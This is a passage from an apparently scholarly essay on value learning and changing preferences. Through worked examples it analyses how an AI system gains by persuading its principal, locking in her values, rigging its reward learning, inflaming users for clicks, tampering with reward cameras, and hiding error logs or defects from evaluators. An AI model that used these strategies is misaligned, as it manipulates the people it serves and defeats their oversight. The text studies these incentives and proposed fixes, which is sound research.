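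A commenter there objected that an action becomes a positive training example because the owner calls it "friendly", so a system that learns to make him say "friendly" has generalised correctly from its examples. The reply was that the owner's word makes an action a training example but doesn't make it an instance of what the AI is meant to identify. That is true of what the designers had in mind, but it doesn't tell them whether their system has learnt to pursue that or the owner's word, since honestly labelled examples fit both.

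Designers can also reject the premise about timing by choosing the fixed reading. But they can adopt the shifting reading by accident. The easiest way to find out whether Ada approves of a building is to build it and ask her, and an objective that rewards her answer depends on what she thinks once the building is up.

In a third arrangement, the assistant always acts on Ada's current beliefs. In March it then has no reason to win her over to car parks, because by her March beliefs a car park is worth 0. But it does have a reason to stop her changing her mind, because if she came to favour car parks by June, it would then build one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values when it learns new ones, and they affect how willing it is to learn. Preventing Ada from outgrowing her earlier preferences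 is called lock-in, and it harms her too.

The assistant doesn't need great power over Ada's beliefs for persuasion to be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that persuasion works. If the assistant can see whether it has worked before choosing what to build, persuasion is worth 9p + 4(1 − p) − 1, which is more than 4 whenever p exceeds 0.2. If it has to commit to the car park beforehand, persuasion is worth 9p − 1, and p has to exceed 5/9, or about 0.56. Designers can't easily take this power away. Yudkowsky notes that talking to someone changes them, so an AI that can't modify its programmer can't talk to him. If the designers forbid particular methods, the AI has a motive to look for others.

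The assumption that nothing else counts against persuading Ada would no longer hold if the system were penalized for changing her beliefs. In this example, the system would gain nothing from persuasion once the total penalty reached 5. In general, the penalty has to exceed the largest gain the system could ever get by changing a principal's beliefs, and designers don't know that gain in advance.

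### A common scale for two sets of beliefs

The premise that some other belief is easier to satisfy requires comparing Ada's present scores with her later ones, which is hard to justify. The numbers 4 and 0 represent her present preferences, including her preferences among gambles. Multiplying both numbers by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to both, doesn't change those preferences. Her present scores could just as well be 40 and 0, and her later ones could be 0.9 for the car park and 0 for the museum. With 0.9 in place of 9, persuasion is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the assistant leaves her alone.

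The argument therefore requires a common scale for Ada's scores before and after persuasion. Multiplying the later scores by 5/9 or less removes the gain, and any larger factor leaves some of it. Neither her preferences in March nor those in June determine the factor. Economists have the same problem when they try to add one person's welfare to another's.

Designers could set the scale by a rule that gives the option Ada likes least a score of 0 and the option she likes best a score of 1, under each set of beliefs. The museum then scores 1 before persuasion and the car park scores 1 after it, so persuading her only lowers the total. But this assumes the assistant is sure of getting the museum built. Suppose the museum depends on a grant that has a 60 per cent chance of coming through, and that otherwise the plot stays empty, which scores 0 under either set of beliefs. Persuasion lowers the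 score by a quarter of the museum's value, as before, which is now 0.25. Leaving Ada alone is therefore worth 0.6, and persuading her is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Yudkowsky makes the general point that even if the designers bound the utility function, the AI still has a motive to make the programmer want something that it can obtain with near certainty.

The result also depends on which options the rule counts. Suppose Ada dreams of an opera house that would score 8 but that the town can't afford. Including it lowers the museum's value to 0.5 and the penalty for persuasion to 0.125. If persuasion would still make the car park her favourite, the assistant again gains by persuading her, getting 0.875 instead of 0.5, even with the grant guaranteed.

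A stricter rule removes the gain from persuasion in every case by subtracting from each score the best expected score that the assistant could achieve under the same beliefs. Building the museum for an unpersuaded Ada then scores 4 − 4 = 0, and building the car park for a persuaded Ada scores 9 − 9 − 1 = −1, where the final 1 is the deduction for persuading her. Before that deduction, the best expected score is zero under every belief. However, the rule doesn't reflect how much Ada cares about anything, and designers would choose it because it gives the result they want. If there is no deduction for persuasion, the two plans tie and the assistant may do either. The assistant also has to estimate the best achievable score for every belief it could induce, and underestimating the score for a belief makes inducing that belief attractive again.

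A theorem of Armstrong and colleagues gives another reason not to rely on the scale. If the learner can rig what it learns, some relabelling of the reward functions makes its best policy give up reward as measured by every one of them. So a system may be leaving Ada alone only because of the present numbers.

The fixed reading uses only one set of beliefs, so it doesn't need a common scale for the principal's beliefs at different times. It still needs one across the assistant's hypotheses about what those beliefs are. Ana's assistant, which didn't know whether she cared more about rest or music, scored a day of reading at 6 and a concert at 4.4. Multiplying all the scores under the music hypothesis by ten would raise the concert's score to 33.2 and leave reading at 6. A bad scale leads the assistant to plan Ana's Saturday badly, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to change her beliefs.

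### If Ada believes manipulation is bad

One could reply that the objective already protects Ada, because she thinks it is bad for anyone to manipulate her. Suppose this belief subtracts 10 from the score of any plan that involves manipulating her. On the fixed reading, the plan to persuade her and build the car park was already unattractive, and its score falls from −1 to −11.

On the shifting reading, the plan is judged by what Ada thinks of manipulation at the end. If she still objects to it, the plan is worth 8 − 10 = −2 and the assistant leaves her alone. But her objection is one of her evaluative beliefs, so the assistant can try to change it as well. If it can convince her that a mayor is lucky to have an adviser who shapes her opinions, and doing so subtracts a further 2, the plan is worth 6, which is more than 4. Her objection protects her only if removing it subtracts at least 4.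 She might also believe that nobody should tamper with her views on manipulation, but the assistant could try to change that belief too.

Designers could fix this one belief as of 1 March and let the others shift. The penalty of 10 would then apply whatever Ada later believed, and persuasion would be worth −2 again. This seems a sensible compromise if the aim is to let Ada's tastes in buildings develop freely. But it is needed because the shifting reading can't protect her on its own, and it works only if her beliefs in March determine what counts as manipulation.

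### Satisfying a rule by changing its condition

The debate about requirements of rationality has a parallel distinction between wide and narrow scope, which can be applied to the rule that the assistant ought to build what Ada believes is best. With *wide scope*, the "ought" governs the whole conditional, so the assistant ought to make it true that, if Ada believes a building is best, the town gets it. With *narrow scope*, the "ought" governs only the part after the condition, so if Ada believes a building is best, the assistant ought to make it true that the town gets it.

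The assistant can comply with the wide-scope rule either by building the museum or by making Ada stop believing that the museum is best. Under the narrow-scope rule, the assistant ought to build the museum while she believes it is best, and changing her mind doesn't fulfil that obligation. But if the assistant causes her to believe that the car park is best, the belief it induced creates an obligation to build the car park instead.

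Broome's principle of Enkrasia has wide scope, so a person who believes she ought to do something can comply by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. This form is attractive partly because a foolish belief doesn't create a requirement to act on it. Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, describes a comparable norm of reason, which someone violates if he thinks it desirable to keep fit and thinks he could do so by swimming, but doesn't think swimming is at all desirable. He can end the violation by giving up any part of this combination.

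Kolodny objects in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that a person can reason her way to only one of the two ways of complying. She can reason from the belief that she ought to see a dentist to the intention to see one, but not from the fact that she doesn't intend to go to the conclusion that she needn't. This seems right, and it explains why wide scope does little harm within one person's thinking. But the objection doesn't help Ada, because the assistant is changing someone else's belief rather than its own. That is an action, and the assistant can reason its way to it just as it can to pouring concrete.

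Like the wide-scope rule, the shifting reading rewards a match between Ada's belief and the building, whichever of the two the assistant changes, but it also scores some matches higher than others. On the fixed reading, scope no longer matters. The rule's condition is about what Ada believed on 1 March, and nothing the assistant does in April can change that, so the assistant can comply only by building the museum.

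### What fixing the date doesn't solve

The assistant still has to find out what Ada believed on 1 March, and much of its evidence will come after that date. By May she has talked to it for two months. If she now likes car parks, she may sincerely say that she always has. An assistant that understands its own influence on her will give this answer little weight, so it has no reason to lead her to give it. But it may still have accidentally made her own account, its best source of evidence, less reliable.

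The danger is greater if the designers treat what Ada says in May as an accurate record of what she believed in March. Persuading her and building the car park then scores 8 again, because the objective in practice still depends on what she says in May. Ada's notes from before the assistant started work would be better evidence, if someone keeps them where the assistant can't alter them. If the objective refers to what she would have come to believe without the assistant, the evidence is weaker still, because nobody observes a town where the assistant stayed switched off.

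Fixing the date also requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this for learning processes that the learner can't influence, and add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Ada's beliefs in March don't cover everything. Suppose that in June a firm offers to build a depot for delivery drones on the plot, and Ada had never thought about drones. If the assistant scores options she had never considered at 0, it will reject every new idea that costs anything. If it scores the depot by its resemblance to options she had considered, someone has to decide whether a drone depot is more like a car park or a post office. The assistant could ask Ada, but her answer would depend partly on how it described the depot, and she would be forming a new belief in June rather than reporting one she held in March.

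The philosopher Toby Ord, whose summary of Yudkowsky's position prompted the 2008 post, raised a related difficulty in the comments. He asked whether someone whose preferences change meant something different by "I should" before the change, or was mistaken at one of the two times. He also asked what to say if she changed because of better information. The fixed reading works when the new information is about facts. If a survey shows that the museum's foundations would pollute the town's water, Ada's March beliefs already count against polluting it. But if a friend convinces her that she had given too little weight to people who can't reach the town without a car, her evaluative beliefs change, and the fixed reading excludes that change however good the friend's argument was.

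Yudkowsky's own view allows for such arguments. He suggests that a question or a framework stays fixed, while moral arguments can change a person's values, and even what she counts as a moral argument, as long as these changes develop from her starting point. This view would extend Ada's March beliefs to drones and to her friend's argument. But the objective would then refer to what she would accept if she started from those beliefs, and the assistant would need some way to tell which arguments count.

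## When a learner gains by steering what it learns

Ada's assistant gained by persuading her because its score depended on her final beliefs, and it could change them. A learner that never meets a person can gain in the same way if its actions affect what it concludes about its goal. Armstrong and colleagues work out when this happens, whether the evidence about the goal is a mayor's opinion, a letter in an envelope or a coin toss.

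### What counts as learning a goal

The learner takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each. A history h is the complete record of these actions and observations, and a reward function R gives every history a number. A *reward-learning process* is a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R, given a complete history h.

The definition covers much that nobody would ordinarily call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the paper, describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. If the AI writes "death" on the ground and then treats whatever is written there as the answer, it has still followed a reward-learning process by this definition.

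The learner tries to score well by whichever reward function it ends up with. Its expected score under a policy π is

Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The policy affects this total in two ways. It changes what happens, and so how well the learner does by a given reward function. It can also change which reward function the process arrives at.

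A process is *unriggable* if the learner can't change, on average, the reward function it will end up with. In symbols, the average

Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R

has to be the same for every policy π, and the same must hold from any point partway through a history. This is an average of whole reward functions, so the result might be half of one function plus half of another. If the average depends on the policy, the process is *riggable*. Ordinary evidence obeys a similar rule. Someone who thinks a hidden coin is equally likely to show heads or tails can become certain by looking at it, but can't expect looking to favour heads. Turning the coin over by hand would break the rule.

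A process is *uninfluenceable* if it works by finding out facts that the learner's actions can't change. Write μ for a way the world might respond to whatever the learner does. For the process to be uninfluenceable, there has to be a rule P(R | μ) that says how probable each reward function is in each such world, with

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about which world the learner is in.

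### A child asks a parent for advice

The paper's running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and adopts the matching reward function. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker's function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child knows beforehand about the parents' answers.

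| What the child knows | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, half the time each | The same | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, half the time each | The same | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

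If the parents agree, the child can discover which career they recommend by asking either of them. If the child already knows that they disagree and what each will say, there is nothing to discover. The child then chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother because her answer is worth 10 rather than 1.

In the middle row, no fact about the world settles which function is correct. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". When the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker's function, so that function must be correct in every world where she would say so, including this one. By the same reasoning about the father, the doctor's function must also be correct in this world. They can't both be right. Yet the child can't push the result either way, because each parent is equally likely to give each answer.

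New information can easily upset this balance. *Reward function learning*, an earlier blog post, describes a robot that can take instructions from an adult or from an infant who answers at random, and points out that a process may stop being unriggable once the robot knows more. Suppose the child in the middle row overhears that the mother will say "doctor". Asking her is now worth 1, and asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the child asks the father. A designer who tested the process before the learner knew the mother's answer would not have seen this preference.

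### How the two conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The learner can act to find out which world it is in, but it can't change how likely each world was to be the real one. So its average reward function stays the same whatever it does.

An unriggable process can still be influenceable. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. According to the blog post, this set may have to include impossible worlds.

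The uninfluenceable substitute can also look very odd. In the middle row, it assigns the world in which both parents would say "banker" one and a half times the banker's function minus half the doctor's. It assigns each world in which they disagree an equal mixture of the two functions. If the mother says "banker", these two kinds of world are equally likely, and the average is exactly the banker's function, as it should be. But neither parent ever recommended counting success as a doctor against the child. The proof shows that the behaviour is consistent with learning some fact, but it doesn't show that a designer would care about that fact.

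Uninfluenceable processes can also be bad in simpler ways. *Reward function learning* gives as examples a process whose conclusion never changes, one that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite, and one that asks the infant.

### Losing by every standard and losing on purpose

Suppose that asking the mother now costs the child one point, whichever reward function applies, and that the child knows she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". By the banker's function, asking the mother earns 9 points and asking the father earns 10. By the doctor's function, the scores are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by both functions. But the child scores each choice by the function that the parent's answer would give it, so it compares 9 points as a banker with 1 as a doctor and asks the mother.

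The theorem in the previous section about relabelling reward functions concerns losses of this kind, where the learner serves none of the candidate goals. In other cases of rigging, the learner at least serves one candidate goal at the expense of another. A learner whose learning process is unriggable never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every candidate.

An agent can still behave perversely when its learning process is unriggable. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads it plays white and earns a point if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns a point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function has a one-half chance of applying whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the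 agent earns its point by losing, so it can guarantee a full point by resigning. Playing honestly against an equal opponent, it might expect only about half a point.

Unriggability is a condition on averages, so it does not rule out reversals that cancel out. Suppose Ada is equally likely to favour the museum or the car park, and her assistant always persuades her of the opposite. She would still end up wanting the museum half the time, so a test of the average would not detect that the assistant had reversed her opinion in every case.

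### The experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tried the parent example on a small grid. The learner starts with the father one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The banker's function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 each turn. The first parent the learner visits determines which function applies, and until then each has a probability of one half.

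They compared this standard learner with a second one, for which the right function is defined as the one the mother would name. They trained both with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will lead to in each situation, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setting.

| What the learner knows | What the standard learner does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the second learner |
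|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

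In the first setting, the standard learner asks the mother a pointless question, since it can already predict that she will say "banker". It asks because the process makes the banker's function certain only if her answer is in the history. It therefore takes five turns to walk to her and back to the money, when it could have gone straight to the money in one.

In the second case, the learner refuses to ask. Asking either parent would commit it to the doctor's function, which can yield at most 1. If it never asks, the banker's function keeps half the weight, and the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it. The learner can work out what the answer would be, but under the rule that knowledge has no effect.

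In the third setting, the learner asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents agree, his advice is as good as the mother's, and the learner averages 5.2. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, the penalty for taking three turns. The average of the two scores is 2.45.

These results can be calculated from the rules of the grid, and the training mainly confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm reaches them. They don't show how often real systems behave like this. The third result also depends on the stipulation that the mother is right. If the father's answer had been the standard, the second learner would have been the one walking to the wrong parent.

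The blog post gives a counterintuitive counterpart to the refusal to ask. Two guards know whether people prefer cake or death, and one of them always lies. The AI might ask a guard at random and believe him, or it might carefully establish which guard is truthful before it asks. The careless procedure is unriggable, but the AI can rig the careful one because it commits itself only once it is sure. If the truthful guard is likely to say "cake" and death is easier to provide, the AI does better to stop its inquiries just short of certainty, or to use the delay to force a different answer out of him.

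### Learning what the answer would have been

The second learner on the grid illustrates a general repair. Designers choose a default policy π₀, which the learner need not follow. The right reward function is then the one the process would have arrived at if the learner had followed π₀:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

What would have happened under π₀ is a fact about the world that the learner's actions can't change, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The envelope instruction works the same way in the version based on what someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. For Ada, π₀ might be to ask her a few plain questions about the plot and then do nothing. The assistant could still talk her into favouring car parks, but that wouldn't change how she would have answered those questions.

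*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same device for systems that answer questions. Suppose a system earns reward for accurate forecasts of share prices. If people trust it enough, a forecast that a company will be worthless may ruin the company and so come true. A counterfactual oracle earns reward for predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it gains nothing from self-fulfilling forecasts.

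The repair requires accurate predictions of events that never take place. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) think a system can learn to make these predictions if people form opinions in a stable way that is the same in real and hypothetical cases. They also warn that the system may ignore a real correction because nobody would have made it under the default policy. Suppose the assistant's plans for the museum alarm Ada so much that she tells it to stop. Under the default policy, it would only have asked its questions, so there would have been no plans to alarm her. The assistant therefore learns nothing from her instruction about the reward function it is meant to serve.

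Armstrong and colleagues warn that letting people make such corrections will almost certainly make a process riggable, because the system's actions affect what people correct. Settling everything in advance would mean defining even what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Their paper ends with the hope that there are compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. *Reward function learning* similarly suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for human feedback if someone can measure and limit it.

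### An objective about a person's mind can pass the test

A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a more basic doubt about the definitions. Suppose a learning process assigns probability one to the same reward function whatever happens, and that function counts how often a teacher smiles. The process is unriggable and uninfluenceable because nothing the learner does can change its reward function. But the learner still has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes her smile.

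The doubt goes deeper than one silly objective. For any process, riggable or not, define a new reward function that gives each history the score

R*(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R(h).

A learner that started with R* and had nothing left to learn would behave exactly like the original learner. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from R* whether the process behind it was riggable, and say that they are assessing learning processes, not behaviour.

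The shifting reading can be described as a process that takes Ada's final beliefs as the reward function, which makes it riggable. It can also be described as one unchanging function that scores each outcome by the beliefs she holds at the end of it. That leaves nothing to learn, so the process is trivially uninfluenceable. Under both descriptions, the assistant persuades her and builds the car park to get a reward of 8 instead of 4. Designers who show that a process is uninfluenceable therefore still have to check that none of the candidate reward functions depends on something in the principal's mind that the system can change.

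### Drawing the routes to a reward

A causal influence diagram makes this check easier. It shows a system's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. Arrows show what affects what, except that arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect her clicks both directly and by changing her opinions. The recommender has an *instrumental control incentive* on her opinions if, under every best policy, making her opinions respond to some other choice of posts would change the expected reward, with the posts' direct effect on clicks held fixed.

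Suppose a user clicks on political posts 40 per cent of the time when she is calm and 60 per cent when she is angry, and that seeing them makes her angry. She clicks on other posts 45 per cent of the time. The recommender gets the most clicks by showing political posts, at a rate of 60 per cent. If she saw the same posts but stayed calm, as she would have with other posts, the rate would be 40 per cent. The recommender therefore gains 20 percentage points by making her angry. This gain is its only reason to choose political posts, since without it other posts would get more clicks.

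Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a reward. Without such a chain, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, but a chain means only that some numbers would produce it, not necessarily the real ones. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well its author knows what affects what.

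Their fix is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. In the example, political posts then earn 40 and the others 45, so the recommender shows the others. The model has to predict the clicks of the user as she was, and one way to ensure this is to train it on posts that people see one at a time. The posts may still change her opinions as a side effect, but the definition excludes side effects because the system isn't using them to earn reward.

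On the shifting reading, the assistant can affect its score by changing Ada's final beliefs. On the fixed reading, it still learns from what she says in May, so her later beliefs can affect the score, but only through the assistant's own later decisions. A rule in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* covers the fixed reading. If a variable can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative.

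The same paper describes an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds. The program that computes the reward initially rewards rocks by mistake, but visiting the user corrects it. The agent can also alter the program by stepping on certain squares. A standard learner makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, but foresees that a later function would direct its later steps, avoids the user and gathers rocks. This is lock-in, as with the assistant that stopped Ada from changing her mind. If the agent instead plans as though its current function would direct all its steps, it has no reason to avoid the user or seek the correction, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

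### A game in which preferences stay the same

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the formal version of Russell's three principles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from what she does.

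In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that all values of θ are equally likely and that hers is 0.49. If she acted as though she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 from her own production and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Earlier methods assumed that the person does what is best in isolation, so they did not allow for this kind of teaching.

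The robot has no incentive to change what she wants, because it can't. θ is defined as a set of "static reward parameters", which are drawn at random before the first move and which no move can change. Suppose instead that the robot could persuade her to care only about paperclips, and that the payoff followed her new preference. Ninety paperclips would then be worth 90, compared with 50 for the even mixture. The original game excludes this gain of 40 by definition, so we can't learn from it whether a robot would pursue such a gain in a world where people can be persuaded.

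One could defend the assumption by choosing the fixed reading and taking θ to be what the person wants on the first day. But the robot then has the same difficulty as Ada's assistant in May, because its evidence comes from someone it has already influenced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested treating people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what serves θ best and seldom make costly mistakes. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues object that this doesn't describe evidence the system has tampered with, such as the choices of someone in whom the robot has accidentally created a taste for paperclips. The designer has to supply the correct account of how evidence relates to θ, because the robot never observes θ and so can't check the account itself.

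A system that wants better evidence is not always gentle. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates someone to find out her preferences. Their proof that the system wants only more informative evidence also assumes that the person's answers affect nothing except what the system learns, which isn't true of people. In a discussion under *Reward function learning*, one participant says that when an AI asks someone about her preferences, the AI learns about them, she learns about them, and she forms new ones. He thinks nobody can cleanly separate these three effects. Another replies that a system looking for information has no use for a question whose answer it can predict. That is right as long as the answer reports a preference she already has. If answering would create the preference, and the system's goal follows it, the system may ask in order to create that preference,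 even if it can predict the answer.

Many systems that learn from people are structured differently from this game. In reward modelling, a system trains a model of the reward on people's feedback while it acts, and that model determines the reward it receives. Everitt and colleagues compare diagrams of the two setups. In the cooperative game, an arrow runs directly from the human's preferences to the reward. In reward modelling, her preferences reach the reward only through her feedback, which depends on what the system has done. The system's actions can therefore affect its reward through her judgements.

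### Rating what seems to have happened

In the cases so far, the system gained by changing what a person wants or thinks good. It can also gain by affecting what that person believes has happened. The objective described earlier combined Ana's view of what is worth doing with the assistant's information about the facts. If Ana provides the score, it depends on her information rather than the assistant's.

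*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models an evaluator who sees only part of what a system did. A belief function gives the probability she assigns to each possible sequence of events, given what she observed. In one example, a system installs software and she reads the log. The system can discard error messages, so an empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that the system concealed a failure.

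Suppose the principal scores a failure she knows about at −4 and a clean stop at 0, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that an empty log conceals a failure. A system that fails gets −4 if it leaves the message in view and 0.25 × (−4) = −1 if it hides the message. Hiding the message gives a higher score unless she is certain that every empty log conceals a failure, in which case a system that stopped cleanly would also get −4. Even at 25 per cent, her suspicion lowers the score of a system that stopped cleanly from 0 to −1, which gives it a reason to put effort into looking good.

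This can happen even if she isn't foolish. The model assumes that she only believes in sequences of events that could have produced what she saw. It also allows her to be more suspicious of some empty logs than others, although the worked example treats a log that is empty throughout the same as one that goes blank after a successful installation. Her dislike of failures never changes.

Everitt and colleagues describe a mechanical version of the problem in their paper on reward tampering. On another of their grids, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the program that computes its reward counts them as real. One remedy, which they take from Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent itself believes, since an agent that has taped up the pictures knows that they are pictures. This brings the assistant's information back into the objective, but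 somebody has to be able to read the agent's beliefs accurately, and a program that misread them would give the agent something new to exploit.

Fixing the date of Ada's evaluative beliefs does not stop the assistant from misleading her about the building. Suppose the objective refers to what she believed was good on 1 March, and she scores the finished building by that standard. The assistant then gains nothing by persuading her that car parks are better. But it could still build a museum with a leaking roof, which is cheaper, and show her round only on dry days so that she doesn't notice the leak.

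## Whose preferences count when preferences change

If an assistant uses the beliefs its principal held on a fixed date, it can't gain by changing her beliefs, but her earlier beliefs then have authority over her later life. Philosophers have long asked whether earlier beliefs deserve that authority. They have mostly considered people deciding for themselves, so their answers apply only partly to a machine that decides on someone's behalf and can also change what she wants.

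### Desires a person has lost or doesn't have yet

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against the Self-interest Theory, on which each person should do whatever is best for her over her whole life. If fulfilling her desires is what is good for her, the theory seems to have to count her past, present and future desires equally.

Parfit imagines that he has worked and paid for fifty years to save Venice. He wants Venice saved even if he later stops caring about it, whereas someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if they still feel like it by then. Then a new passion takes over, and he stops caring about Venice. He has only a few years left to live, so if a desire's strength and duration both count, his old desire may outweigh all his present and future ones. In that case, it would be irrational for him to cancel his payments.

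A defender of the Self-interest Theory might say that people can ignore a desire they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, but thinks it applies equally to future desires. He uses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Under the theory, he should give both sets of values equal weight, and so perhaps should not sign petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to give equal weight to values one now considers worthless.

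Other desires lapse without any change of mind. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later wanted something else. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. Most of us would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. But if a desire counts for nothing because the person no longer has it, it is hard to see why a desire the person doesn't have yet should count in full.

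Parfit concludes, in a passage quoted in the abstract of *Parfit's P*, that we should accept the Critical Present-aim Theory. On this theory, a person's reasons depend on what she wants and values when she acts, except that some aims are irrational and others may be rationally required. The main difficulty is that her present values may be mistaken. Parfit admits that it can seem arrogant to assume one is more likely to be right now than at other times. He replies that this doubt, if sound, supports giving weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, not only to one's own past and future values.

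He also considers someone who expects to grow wiser. If she can predict a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement, she has in effect already changed her mind. But an assistant may predict in March that Ana will see things differently in June, while Ana herself has no idea. It then has to choose between Ana's current values and her future ones, neither of which are its own.

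### Choices that change the standard

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who will prefer to be unmarried if she marries, and married if she doesn't. Whichever life she leads, the other is better by the standard she then has. Bykvist argues that the problem is worse than an unstable standard, because two natural claims may conflict: that a person's preferences settle which of two lives is better for her, and that her desires settle whether a life is good for her. Someone who explains well-being by people's attitudes may have to weaken one of these claims. An assistant on the shifting reading can't do well by arranging either life for her, only by breaking the link between her situation and her preferences.

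Giving more weight to desires that last would make the standard steadier. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that desire theories of well-being give the wrong weight to fleeting and long-standing desires unless they account for a desire's average strength and duration. A theory that accounts for both would give little weight to an enthusiasm an assistant created last week. But an assistant that stays with someone for decades would then have a reason to instil a convenient preference early and maintain it.

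L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that people can't properly evaluate in advance. An experience is epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she values. Having a child may do both. Paul answers that a person can choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. She can answer that without knowing what the experience will be like, but it doesn't help her much in choosing between two such experiences or in ruling out a terrible one. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, draw on Paul to argue against anchoring people to their current values, since this may keep them from experiences that would change those values.

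Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. She may give her own values a bit more weight, but she must also give some weight to the values of the future selves who will live with the result, and perhaps to those of past selves who made sacrifices for her. So someone who doesn't currently want a child can still be rational in adopting one.

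Pettigrew admits that these duties leave the exact weights open. Christine Korsgaard's reply to Parfit suggests a deeper objection to dividing a person into selves. Korsgaard argues that a person making a decision must choose among her desires by a principle she regards as her own, and that this practical necessity makes her a single agent. An assistant might then look for that principle instead of combining her selves' preferences, but the principle can change too.

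For a machine, the more serious difficulty is that which selves belong to the collective depends on the choice. A parent who adopts may become a new self whose values she can't control, but an assistant might be able to choose which future self its principal becomes. It could then do well by choosing one who is easy to please.

### A model in which the reward function can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem for reinforcement learning in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may get the most reward by easing her worries about her health, so that she is content to eat badly.

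The usual mathematical model of such a system, a Markov decision process, has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

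T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

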